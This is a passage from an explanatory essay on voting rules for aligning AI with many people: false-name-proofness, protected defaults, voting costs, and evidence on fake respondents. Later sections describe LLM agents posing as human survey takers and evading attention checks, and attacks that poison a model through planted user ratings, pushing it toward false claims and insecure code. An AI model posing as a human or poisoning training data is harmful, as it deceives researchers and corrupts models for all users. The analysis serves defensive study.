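Here d is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the pairs that annotator i labels reveal less about the behaviours the model might adopt. The bound halves when each annotator labels four times as many comparisons. If everyone is honest, the average reward also approaches the best possible as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but the comparisons have to grow faster. One part of the error is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, so if the number of annotators doubles, each must label about four times as many comparisons just to keep that part constant.

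The guarantee applies to a fixed list of annotators, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assume is representative of the population. It does not cover added annotators, who can shift a median without lying about their preferences.

### Ordinary RLHF and exaggeration

Wojtowicz and colleagues get a more favourable result for a narrower problem. In their model, people's utilities are also weighted sums of features, and the AI system answers each question by choosing between two responses. Random dictatorship is then strategyproof, because a person's report affects each question only through which response it favours, and an honest report always raises the probability of the response they prefer. Any rule that holds a separate vote on each question, including majority rule, is also strategyproof as long as support for a response never lowers its probability.

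These extra strategyproof rules do not contradict Gibbard's theorem, which applies only when every ranking of the outcomes is possible. Here, an outcome is a set of answers to many questions, and some rankings of these sets are impossible for someone whose utility is a weighted sum.

Random dictatorship can still do badly in this model. If 99 people slightly prefer A and one person would suffer enormously from it, random dictatorship chooses A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of possible welfare lost in such cases can get arbitrarily close to 100%. They found no conflict this extreme in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and the loss there was limited.

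Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, rewards exaggeration when honest annotators label inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose value for response y is 0.5 higher than for y′ picks y in only 62% of comparisons. If that person is one of a hundred equally active annotators and starts picking y every time, the trained model's probability of producing y rises by about 0.38 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that scaling up one's reported preferences always helps, even if only slightly, so there is no best report.

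If honest annotators always pick the response they prefer, they gain nothing by lying, because a label has only two values and leaves them no room to exaggerate. RLHF is then strategyproof in this model. But the model covers only a system that chooses between two responses with the probabilities that training produces. When developers optimise harder and the system chooses among many responses, RLHF acts more like a Borda election, and annotators can gain by burying a rival to their favourite.

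Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the designer fixes each person's chance of being the dictator before anyone reports. In ordinary RLHF, these chances depend on each person's share of the labels, so someone who enters the labelling pool under several names can raise their chance even if they answer every question truthfully.

### When one person can use many names

Suppose one of the hundred people in a random dictatorship adds 99 names. That person controls 100 of the 199 ballots, so the chance that the draw picks one of theirs rises from 1% to about 50%. If they are one of B's forty supporters, B's chance rises from 40% to about 70%. Majority rule with two options is also strategyproof and has the same weakness.

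A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain in this way. To define this exactly, let $P_N$ be the rankings of a group of voters N, let $f(P_N)$ be the result, and let $\succsim_i$ mean "voter i likes at least as much as". If voter i belongs to N and votes honestly, then for every set of extra names N′ we need

$$f(P_N) \succsim_i f(P_{N\cup N'})$$

The weak form of false-name-proofness requires this only when every extra name repeats voter i's own ballot. The strong form requires it whatever ballots the extra names cast. Participation, the property that nobody does better by staying away, has a similar definition:

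$$f(P_N) \succsim_i f(P_{N\setminus\{i\}})$$

Most of the literature uses "false-name-proof" for the strong form. Bonifacio and Fioravanti study the weak form because it covers the simplest way to cheat, which is to keep refreshing a web page and clicking the same option. A voter can do that without working out which other ballots might help.

### Why a repeated ballot must change nothing

A single-winner rule that satisfies both the weak form and participation must ignore duplicate ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove this in a few lines. Suppose x wins when Erin votes once, and y wins when a second name casts the same ballot.

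By weak false-name-proofness, Erin must like x at least as much as y, because otherwise she would gain by adding the second name. That name could also belong to a real person, Frank, with the same preferences as Erin. By participation, Frank must like y at least as much as x, because otherwise he would do better by not voting. Since they have the same preferences and neither is indifferent between any two different options, x and y must be the same option.

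Repeating the argument removes every duplicate. An electorate with 60 ballots for A and 40 for B must therefore have the same result as one with a single ballot for each, and so must an electorate with 40 for A and 60 for B. The argument also works for lotteries if both conditions hold for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking, because two lotteries that are equally good under all such utilities give every option the same probability. Random dictatorship satisfies participation, so it had to fail the weak form.

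The proof works because a ballot does not show who cast it, so a rule that gave weight to Frank's vote would also have to give weight to the vote Erin casts under a second name. When most duplicate ballots come from honest people who happen to agree, a rule that meets both conditions therefore gives no weight to many real people's votes.

Anonymity follows from the same argument. Suppose Frank takes Erin's place and casts an identical ballot. We can first add Frank and then remove Erin. Neither step changes the result, because the other person's identical ballot is present each time. Repeating this replacement shows that the result never depends on the voters' names.

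Neither condition alone guarantees anonymity. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule that adopts voter 1's favourite if voter 1 takes part and otherwise keeps the status quo. The rule satisfies participation but favours voter 1. They compare it to a planner who follows a public figure's views on the social network X. If the public figure has no account, someone else can open one in their name and take over the decision.

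A single-winner rule that satisfies both conditions also cannot be neutral, meaning it cannot treat all options alike. When one voter wants A and another wants B, an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a tie, which a single-winner rule cannot do. The same problem arises with three options when three voters rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A rule of this kind therefore has to favour some option, and in the 60/40 example it must pick that option whichever side has the majority.

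Choosing a set of items instead of a single option does not avoid the problem when people may have any preferences over sets. For example, a hiring committee might hire every candidate whom at least one member asks for. One member might think two candidates would each be excellent but would quarrel if the committee hired both. If a colleague has already asked for one of them, this member does better by abstaining than by asking for the other. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can satisfy both participation and the weak form here if it also treats all items alike, uses only each voter's favourite set and lets every set win under some ballots.

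### Extra ballots that differ from the original

Some rules that pass the weak test are easy to cheat by submitting slightly different ballots under extra names. Suppose a content filter blocks a topic if it appears on more than half of the distinct lists that people submit. Sixty people want nothing blocked and forty want only topic x blocked, so there are two distinct lists, one empty and one containing x. Topic x is on exactly half of them, so the filter doesn't block it. Submitting more copies of either list changes nothing. But if one of the forty uses a false name to submit a list with both x and y, x is on two of the three distinct lists and the filter blocks it. Topic y is on only one, so it stays unblocked.

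Fioravanti and Massó (2023), in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences*, give an example of a rule that people can manipulate either by adding false names or by lying about their preferences. Applied to the filter, the rule blocks the topic that each person most wants to block. Suppose one person wants to block both x and y but cares more about x, and another wants to block only x. If both are honest, the filter blocks only x. The first person can get both topics blocked by adding a name that asks for y, or by pretending to care most about y, since the other person's ballot already blocks x.

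Strong false-name-proofness rules out both lying and voting under many names. Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, proves that if people are never indifferent between two options, every strongly false-name-proof rule is anonymous and strategyproof. Both properties follow easily if cheats may replace their true ballot as well as add others. An ordinary lie then means replacing the true ballot with a single false one, and if a ballot counted for more under one name than under another, people would use the better name.

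If cheats must keep their true ballot, as in the definition above, strategyproofness needs a little more help. Fioravanti and Massó derive it from the strong form, anonymity and participation. Suppose Erin is thinking of replacing her true ballot with a false one. They compare three situations:

- She casts only the true ballot.
- She casts the true ballot and adds the false one under another name.
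- She casts only the false ballot.

Strong false-name-proofness means that a voter cannot gain by adding a false ballot to her true one. Participation means that she cannot then gain by withdrawing the true ballot. Only the false ballot is left, and anonymity means that the outcome is the same whichever name it is cast under. She therefore never does better by lying than by voting truthfully.

Bu's result also works in the other direction if we add a condition called population monotonicity, which says that when newcomers join and vote, nobody who was already voting ends up better off. Any anonymous, strategyproof rule that meets this condition is strongly false-name-proof. The condition is very demanding. Majority rule fails it because in ordinary elections people often benefit when someone who agrees with them turns up.

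By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof single-winner rule with more than two possible winners must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship is not anonymous when there are at least two voters, so a rule that is both anonymous and strategyproof can have at most two possible winners. With options A, B and C, the rule "A unless everyone prefers B" never picks C, and it is strongly false-name-proof even though its result can change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti's conclusion that only rules with a constant result remain is therefore slightly too strong, though a rule like this one has to exclude all but two options before anyone votes.

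### The neutral rules that remain

A rule that treats all options alike has one remaining possibility, which is to use chance. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every anonymous and neutral lottery rule that is strongly false-name-proof and satisfies participation. With some fixed probability, each of these rules ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise it uses the rule described earlier, which draws two options and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin if voters disagree. The rules differ only in how likely they are to ignore the ballots, so in the 60/40 example they all decide by a fair coin toss.

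Gibbard's theorem helps explain why so few rules are left. A strategyproof lottery can only combine rules that follow one voter with rules that choose between two options. Following a randomly drawn voter rewards people for adding names, so only the two-option rules remain. Within each pair, the number of votes cannot matter, so the rule can only respond to whether all voters agree. A neutral rule must then draw every pair equally often and settle disagreements with a fair coin.

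Voting under extra names also never helps. An added ballot can affect the result only by turning agreement about a pair into disagreement, which replaces a certain winner with a coin flip. Anyone who had already voted honestly was part of that agreement, so the extra ballot could only make a result they wanted less certain.

With many options, these rules perform much worse than a coin flip between A and B. Suppose all hundred people agree that A is the best of ten options. Even if the rule never ignores the ballots, A can win only when it is in the drawn pair. Nine of the 45 possible pairs contain A, so A wins 20% of the time, whereas random dictatorship would pick A every time. In general, with m options, no option can win with probability above 2/m under these rules.

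If sixty of the hundred people put A first and forty put B first, and everyone ranks both above the other eight options, A and B each win about 19% of the time. The other 62% of the time, the winner is one of the other eight. An AI system that used such a rule to choose among thousands of possible responses would almost never pick the best one, even if everybody agreed on which it was.

### Which assumptions the theorems need

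The theorems differ in what they assume, so they leave different ways out:

| Result | Are extra names free? | Must every ranking be possible? | Must the rule treat options alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategyproof single-winner rule with three or more possible winners is a dictatorship | No extra names | Yes | No |
| A strategyproof lottery combines one-voter rules and two-option rules | No extra names | Yes | No |
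| Under the weak form and participation, repeated ballots change nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Under the weak form and participation, no single-winner rule is neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under the strong form, an anonymous and strategyproof single-winner rule has at most two possible winners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Under the strong form and participation, only Conitzer's lotteries are neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes |

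False-name-proofness rules out any gain from using an extra name, however small, which assumes that extra names are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that earlier work made this assumption without stating it. If each name costs something, a rule can give a small reward for extra ballots without making them worthwhile.

Some of the other obstacles disappear if we restrict which preferences people can have. For example, choosing the median is strategyproof on a scale where everyone prefers results closer to their own position. But as Fioravanti and Massó note, it isn't false-name-proof, because a voter at the bottom of the scale can pull the median down by repeating their ballot. No restriction on preferences can fix this, since Bonifacio and Fioravanti's argument about repeated ballots works for any set of allowed rankings.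 Restrictions can allow better rules, but only among those that ignore how many voters submit each ranking.

A single-winner rule can satisfy the weak form and participation without using chance by favouring one option, such as the status quo. This does not restore the influence of the number of voters either.

Dropping the participation requirement would let the number of requests affect the outcome, but only in a strange way. Suppose a filter blocks a topic only if exactly one account asks it to. Someone who repeats the request from a second account cancels the block, so the rule is weakly false-name-proof. But if two strangers both ask, the topic also stays unblocked, and each would have done better to leave the request to the other.

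Even the strong form protects only against cheating by people who already have their own ballot. In the earlier case where one fake supporter of B spoils a unanimous vote for A, the cheat could be someone who is not on the list. That does not violate the strong form, because no existing voter has gained.

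## What can be regained with voting costs, a protected default or restricted preferences?

Voting costs, a protected default and restricted preferences each relax an assumption behind the theorems on false names. The first two also let the outcome depend again on how many voters support each option.

### Charging for extra ballots

Wagman and Conitzer study a vote between A and B in which everyone casts one ballot for free and pays c for each additional one. Winning is worth 1 to each voter, so c is the cost of an additional ballot as a fraction of the value of winning. The voting rule may be randomized. Nobody gains by buying a ballot if it raises their side's probability of winning by at most c.

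This limit almost determines the best rule. A neutral rule must decide a tie by a fair coin toss. Each ballot beyond the tie can add at most c, so a lead of d ballots is worth at most 1/2 + cd. Wagman and Conitzer's rule gives the leading option exactly that much. If A has $x_A$ ballots, B has $x_B$, and A is not behind, then

$$P(A) = \min\left\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

provided B has at least one ballot. If everyone votes for A, it wins for certain, because no voter wants a different result. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other neutral rule that satisfies participation and makes extra ballots unprofitable ever gives the leader a better chance.

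In the 60/40 example with c = 0.01, A wins with probability 70%. A supporter of B who buys 21 ballots raises B's chance from 30% to 51%. That gain is worth 0.21, which is also what the ballots cost, so the supporter only breaks even. Under majority rule, the same purchase would raise B's chance from 0% to 100%. Majority rule becomes safe only when a ballot costs at least half of what winning is worth, because one extra ballot breaks a tie.

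The rule uses chance only when the lead is below 1/(2c), which is 50 ballots at c = 0.01. This cutoff is fixed, while leads tend to grow with the electorate. If each voter is equally likely to favour A or B, the lead is typically 10 ballots among 100 voters and 1,000 among a million. At c = 0.01, the rule then picks the less popular option about 42% of the time with 100 voters, 10% with 10,000 and 1% with a million. With a 60/40 split, the lead reaches 50 at 250 voters. Wagman (2009), in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*, gives the full proof that the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 1 for any fixed c above zero, if voters' preferences are independent.

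### Large stakes and rich voters

The proof keeps c fixed, but important decisions tend to have larger stakes as well as more voters. Suppose an extra name costs a dollar. For someone who values B's victory at $100, c is 0.01. For a company that would gain $10 million, c is one ten-millionth. If the designers assume c is 0.01, the company can buy 70 ballots for $70. This turns A's lead of 20 into a lead of 50 for B and raises B's chance of winning from 30% to 100%, an expected gain of $7 million for the company.

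Wagman and Conitzer note that their results hold as long as every voter's cost is at least c, so the designers must set c low enough for whoever has the most at stake relative to the price of a ballot. If c were one ten-millionth, the company would have no reason to buy ballots, but A's 20-ballot lead would give A only a 50.0002% chance of winning. A would need a lead of five million ballots to be certain of winning.

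Wealth has the same effect. Two people may care equally about a policy, but the price of a ballot deters the richer one less. Requiring effort instead, such as solving a puzzle for each account, is more equal only if nobody can hire others to do it. Wagman proves that if everyone's first ballot also costs money, no rule can satisfy participation, because some voters would pay for a ballot that changes nothing.

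Names may also get cheaper in bulk. Wagman allows any cost schedule in which the total never falls as names are added. Suppose writing a program to create accounts costs a tenth of what winning is worth, and each account is then free. Someone on one side of a tied vote could add any number of ballots for the cost of the program. To make this unprofitable, the rule can't give an option more than a 60% chance, however large its lead, unless the vote is unanimous. More voters no longer help, because an attacker can match any lead at the same price.

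Supporters of the same option can also share the cost. In the 60/40 example, B's forty supporters could split the price of 70 ballots. At c = 0.01 each would pay 0.0175 and gain 0.70. To prevent this, an extra ballot for a side with x supporters can raise that side's chance by at most c/x. The best rule that meets this stricter condition gives A a probability of

$$\tfrac12 + c\left(\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{41}+\dots+\tfrac1{59}\right) \approx \tfrac12 + 0.41\,c$$

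| Price of a ballot as a share of the stake | A's chance if voters act alone | A's chance if they may share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% | 50.04% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 50.4% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 51% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% |

A larger electorate doesn't help here either. A 60/40 split among a million people gives A almost the same chances as in the right-hand column, because the sum depends on the ratio of the two sides and hardly on their size. Cost-sharing therefore removes most of what the voting costs had regained, and people with a common interest often organise.

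Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule for three options, assuming that voters care only about their favourite and that every option gets at least one vote. For four or more options, they give only upper limits on the leader's chance of winning and a method for computing rules in small cases, which have far fewer options than a language model has possible responses.

### A default that fake votes cannot overturn

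If voting costs don't deter every fake identity, designers can plan for some to vote. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* treats the number of identities each voter uses as random and evaluates how likely the vote is to produce the right result. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) requires only an upper limit on the share of fake identities, but it treats the status quo differently from the other options.

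The rule is meant to have two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that fake voters cannot replace the default unless a majority of honest voters want the change. Liveness means that honest voters can replace the default even if every fake voter opposes the change.

Suppose a share s of all votes are fake. In the worst case for safety, all of them support the change. The honest voters make up 1 − s of the total, and more than half of them must also want it, so the change needs more than

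$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

of all votes. A lower threshold would be unsafe, because the fakes plus slightly less than half of the honest voters could reach it.

In the worst case for liveness, all the fakes oppose the change, so it can get at most 1 − s of the votes. This is enough only if

$$1-s > \frac{1+s}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s < \frac13$$

At one third or above, the fakes can block any change, even one that every honest voter wants. Below that, the majority that honest voters need rises quickly with s:

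| Share of fake votes | Share of all votes needed for change | Share of honest voters needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| One third | more than 67% | impossible |

Suppose 60 honest voters prefer A, 40 prefer B, and 20 fake voters back B. Then s is one sixth, and a change needs more than 70 of the 120 votes. If A is the default, B fails with 60 votes. If B is the default, A also fails with 60. The rule protects whichever option is already in place, even when a clear majority of honest voters wants to replace it.

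This is a weaker guarantee than false-name-proofness, since adding extra names can still be worthwhile. Suppose the designers allow for one sixth of votes being fake, so that a change needs more than 58.3% of the vote. If 55 of 100 honest voters want the change and nobody cheats, it fails. If one supporter adds ten fake votes, it passes with 65 of 110. The fake votes have changed the result, but only to one that most honest voters wanted. Cheating in favour of the default is easier. If 60 of the 100 want the change, three fake votes against it will block it, because 60 out of 103 is just under 58.3%.

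The designers also have to know s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample of voters, checking how many are fake, and adding a safety margin. If 40 out of 400 are fake, the true share is probably below 13%, and a threshold of 56.5% would allow for that. But a convincing fake will pass as an honest voter in this check, so the estimate may be too low when the attacker is skilled. If the designers in the 120-vote example expect only ten fakes, they will set the threshold at 65 votes. The 20 actual fakes and 46 honest voters could then pass a change that the other 54 honest voters oppose.

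### Virtual votes for the default

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) get the same protection by adding virtual votes for the default and applying an ordinary rule. With 20 fakes expected, they would add 20 virtual votes for A, one to offset each fake. B then loses by 60 to 80, and it needs more than 70 of the 120 votes cast to win, as before.

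Adding virtual votes for the status quo also works for positions on a line. Suppose the strictness of a content filter is currently 30, and 100 honest people want values spread evenly from 1 to 100. If 20 fakes all report 100, the median rises to about 60. Adding 20 virtual votes at 30 brings it back to 50, the honest median. If the fakes report 0 instead, the median with virtual votes is 30, so the filter doesn't change. As long as there are at least as many virtual votes as fakes, the result lies between the current value and the honest median, so the fakes can stop the filter from moving but can't push it past the honest median.

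Shahaf and colleagues assumed that every honest person votes. Meir and colleagues drop this assumption and consider the worst case, in which everyone who stays at home prefers the default. The designers then have to add one virtual vote for each absent honest person as well as one for each fake. If σ is the share of fakes on the full list of voters and μ is the share of honest people on it who don't vote, the rule can be safe and still allow change only if

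$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

This follows from the earlier threshold. A change still needs votes from more than (1 + σ)/2 of the whole list, but honest people who vote make up only 1 − σ − μ of it. With 100 honest people and 20 fakes, change becomes impossible once 30 honest people don't vote, because the remaining 70 cannot cast the 71 votes needed. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better.

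If the honest people who vote are a random sample of all honest people, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. When a tenth of the list is fake, almost 70% of the list can then be honest people who abstain, compared with just under 35% in the worst case. Real turnout can be much lower. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, even with random abstention, the condition holds only if fakes make up less than about 2.5% of the list. The annotators who train a language model are a far smaller share of the people it affects, so a default could protect those people only if the annotators were a highly representative sample of them and included hardly any fakes.

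Virtual votes for the default work less well with several options if the rule simply picks the one with the most first choices. Suppose 40 honest people choose P and 35 choose Q, while 25 fakes also choose Q. Q gets 60 votes, so the default needs at least 60 virtual votes to stop it. But the fakes could then vote for the default instead, bringing it to 85, and all 75 honest people together could not replace it. Requiring an option to get more than 62.5% of all votes solves this problem, because Q's 60 votes are too few but 75 united honest voters are enough.

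### What the default could be for a trained model

Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that every vote should include the present state of affairs as an option, because otherwise whoever draws up the ballot can veto it by leaving it off. If nothing is in place yet, as when a country writes its first constitution, the default is to have none, and the drafters can return with a better proposal. For an update to an AI model, the natural default is to keep the version already in use. For a first model, it is to release nothing, which a developer that has paid for the training has little reason to accept.

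A default is harder to find for a single response. A refusal is one candidate, but it isn't neutral to someone who needed the medical information they asked for. Another is whatever the model would have said before RLHF, which depends on training text that people can also manipulate.

Developers could build virtual votes into RLHF by adding comparisons in which the default response wins. If A is the default in the 120-vote example, it then has 80 votes, 60 real and 20 virtual, against B's 60. If the base model produces A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of A against B are (80/60)^β, where β sets how far training may move the model. At β = 1 the trained model still produces B 43% of the time, and at β = 10 about 5%. The default is therefore fully protected only if the developers optimise very hard.

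A default also changes whenever a proposal passes. If the designers underestimate the number of fakes once and B passes, B becomes the new default. A's 60 honest supporters then can't reverse the decision, because they need 71 votes.

None of this protects against real new minds. If the 20 newcomers are genuine stakeholders, the share of fakes is zero, so a simple majority is enough to change the default. B ties with A at 60 votes, which leaves the default in place, but B wins with one more newcomer.

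### Approving a list of principles clause by clause

Designers can look for decisions in which people's preferences have a simple structure, instead of imposing voting costs or protecting a default. Suppose a group is choosing which clauses to include in a list of principles for an AI system. A person's preferences are separable if adding a clause they like improves the list for them and adding one they dislike makes it worse, whatever else the list contains.

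Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that Fioravanti and Massó identified every rule for such preferences that is strategyproof, satisfies weak false-name-proofness, and allows any set of items to win. Under these rules, each item passes either with a single vote or only by unanimity, and its requirement is the same for every size of electorate.

The requirement has to stay at one vote or at unanimity, because voters can exploit anything in between by adding names. Suppose two people vote on a clause that one wants and the other opposes. If one vote is enough with two voters but two are needed with three, the clause passes, and its opponent can defeat it by adding a name. If both votes are needed with two voters but two are enough with three, the clause fails, and its supporter can get it through by adding a name. The same argument applies to larger electorates.

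Suppose that 99 of 100 participants want a clause telling the system to admit that it is an AI, and the other wants a clause telling it to recommend their company's products. The first clause fails if clauses need unanimity and that one participant objects, while the second passes if a clause needs only one vote. Under either rule, a participant gains nothing by voting under extra names, but only because a single vote is already enough to block a clause or to add one.

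The designers can set a different voting requirement for each clause. For example, one vote could be enough to add a ban on helping with biological weapons, while permission to lie to users could require unanimity. In a large group, these requirements largely determine the list before anyone votes. If each participant independently has a 99% chance of wanting a clause, it passes a unanimous vote 37% of the time with 100 participants and about once in 23,000 times with 1,000. If one vote is enough, a clause that each of 1,000 participants independently has only a 1% chance of wanting will almost always pass.

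Separability is also a doubtful assumption for principles, because clauses interact. Someone might separately support keeping conversations confidential and reporting threats of violence, yet think that a system with both instructions would behave unpredictably. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that their impossibility result for choosing sets of items returns once the rule has to allow even one non-separable preference.

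### Positions on a line

Preferences are single-peaked when results lie on a scale and everyone prefers those closer to their own position. Someone who reports more than once can move the ordinary median, but Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo showed in 2011 which rules prevent this. Every rule that is strongly false-name-proof, anonymous and efficient (no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody) uses a position fixed in advance. Given n reports, it adds n − 1 virtual reports at that position and takes the median of them all.

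If some people want a value above the fixed position and others want one below it, the median is the fixed position. If everyone is on the same side, the median is the report closest to the fixed position. For example, if the content filter's fixed position is 30 and 100 people want values from 50 to 90, the filter is set to 50. Someone who wants 90 gains nothing by adding more reports of 90, because 50 is still the report closest to 30. But a single newcomer who reports 20 returns the filter to 30, even though the other 100 people all want at least 50.

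This is the method of Meir and colleagues with the maximum useful number of virtual votes. If n people choose between A and B, and A is the default, adding n − 1 virtual votes for A means that B wins only if everyone votes for it. If designers are sure that at most 20 of 120 voters are fake, they need 20 virtual votes to keep those fakes from overturning an honest majority. To make extra names useless to the people who create them, no matter how many they create, designers need 119.

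## How easily can fake respondents be added, and can identity checks keep them out?

A protected default works only while fake respondents cast less than a third of all votes, and the limit is much lower when many honest people don't vote. The best evidence on whether real systems stay under this limit comes from online surveys, some of which recruit from the same crowdwork sites that AI developers use to find annotators.

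### A program that answers surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes a program that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built to complete online surveys without human help. One part reads the questions and enters the answers at a human pace, and a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, generates the answers. For each survey, the program draws a fake respondent's age, sex, race, education, income and home state in proportions taken from census estimates. It also records its answers to keep later ones consistent with them. The model follows one general prompt of about 500 words that gives no guidance on individual questions.

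Westwood evaluated 43,800 responses to 139 questions. He ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and the program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

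A short added instruction made the answers partisan. The share of responses favouring the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while the program's reported party affiliations barely changed. A pollster would therefore not have detected the change by checking the sample for partisan balance.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a sample of 1,599, adding 52 fake responses would overturn a lead of about three percentage points.

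Nobody inserted fakes into a real poll, and the calculation assumes they are already in the sample. Westwood notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and the survey company would then have to select them. Suppose a company has a panel of 100,000 and invites 1,600 at random. An attacker would need 3,250 accounts on the panel to expect 52 fakes in the sample. Surveys that let anyone join are much easier to attack. Westwood thinks surveys that contact random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

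### How many respondents are fake now?

*Reply to Westwood*, by five survey researchers (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), mainly argues that completing a survey is different from getting into one. It says Westwood fails to distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after someone sends them the link, and agents that survive unsupervised on a managed panel. He demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch also track devices and compare each account's behaviour across many surveys. The reply adds that nobody can reproduce his results, because he has not released his code.

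It contains no new data, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it in May 2026. One of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. Both disclose these ties. Their argument about accounts is still sound, and it matches Westwood's own caveat.

Gordon also led a study that measured how common AI responses are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it. The study used only participants with high approval ratings.

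A more independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. It gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to respondents from seven online sources. Five of the tests caught many agents but very few of the people surveyed in person. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of these five.

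| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The online samples had between 76 and 205 respondents, so the percentages are rough, and some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the in-person group's. When asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person. After the flagged responses were removed, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

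The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what the tests were. One expert who knew all five tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that was never detected, although it did not try to evade reCAPTCHA, one of the five. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants were paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it.

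Someone who wants to change the result doesn't need to make money from the survey. At $6.23 each, 52 responses cost $324, which is little to a company or government with a stake in the answer. Even a 1 per cent rate of AI use among 1,599 responses would mean 16 responses, enough to flip the closest of Westwood's seven polls if one person controlled them all. But most current survey fraud seems to be for the payment, and those answers may not all favour the same side.

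### Ratings that train a model

A survey company chooses whom to invite, but almost any user can rate a chatbot's answers, and some developers train on these ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone by choosing prompts and voting answers up or down. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, a tenth of which came from a simulated attacker promoting false claims about an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterward, depending on how the attacker prompted it. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

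The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. A hundred hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised this to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile ratings all push in one direction, while most ordinary ones are about something else and so do not cancel them.

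This resembles the earlier case of an annotator who puts all fifty labels into one topic. The attacker has 1% of the ratings overall but may be almost the only voter on that question. A limit on the share of fakes in the whole dataset, like the one-third limit for a protected default, would therefore offer little protection unless it also held on each topic separately.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model produced insecure code in 60% of programming tasks, but it rarely repeated the false claims about the animal and the financial news. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, these claims appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the training method. They call its effects comparable, but their reported rates, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, are far lower. They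 tested small models, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see.

Genuine ratings are also scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "love" reactions users gave Meta's chatbot, and only about 0.1% of messages received one. A hundred planted reactions would match the number that 100,000 messages normally receive. They would not control the result alone, because the training also used a safety model and a helpfulness model built from expert annotators' comparisons.

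Researchers have simulated similar attacks on public voting systems. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to show that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X rate proposed fact-checks, was more resistant to coordinated attacks in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Simulated attackers needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress every helpful note on the side they targeted. Raters who attacked helpful notes indiscriminately also did great damage, but they could not control which side was harmed.

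### Removing unreliable annotators

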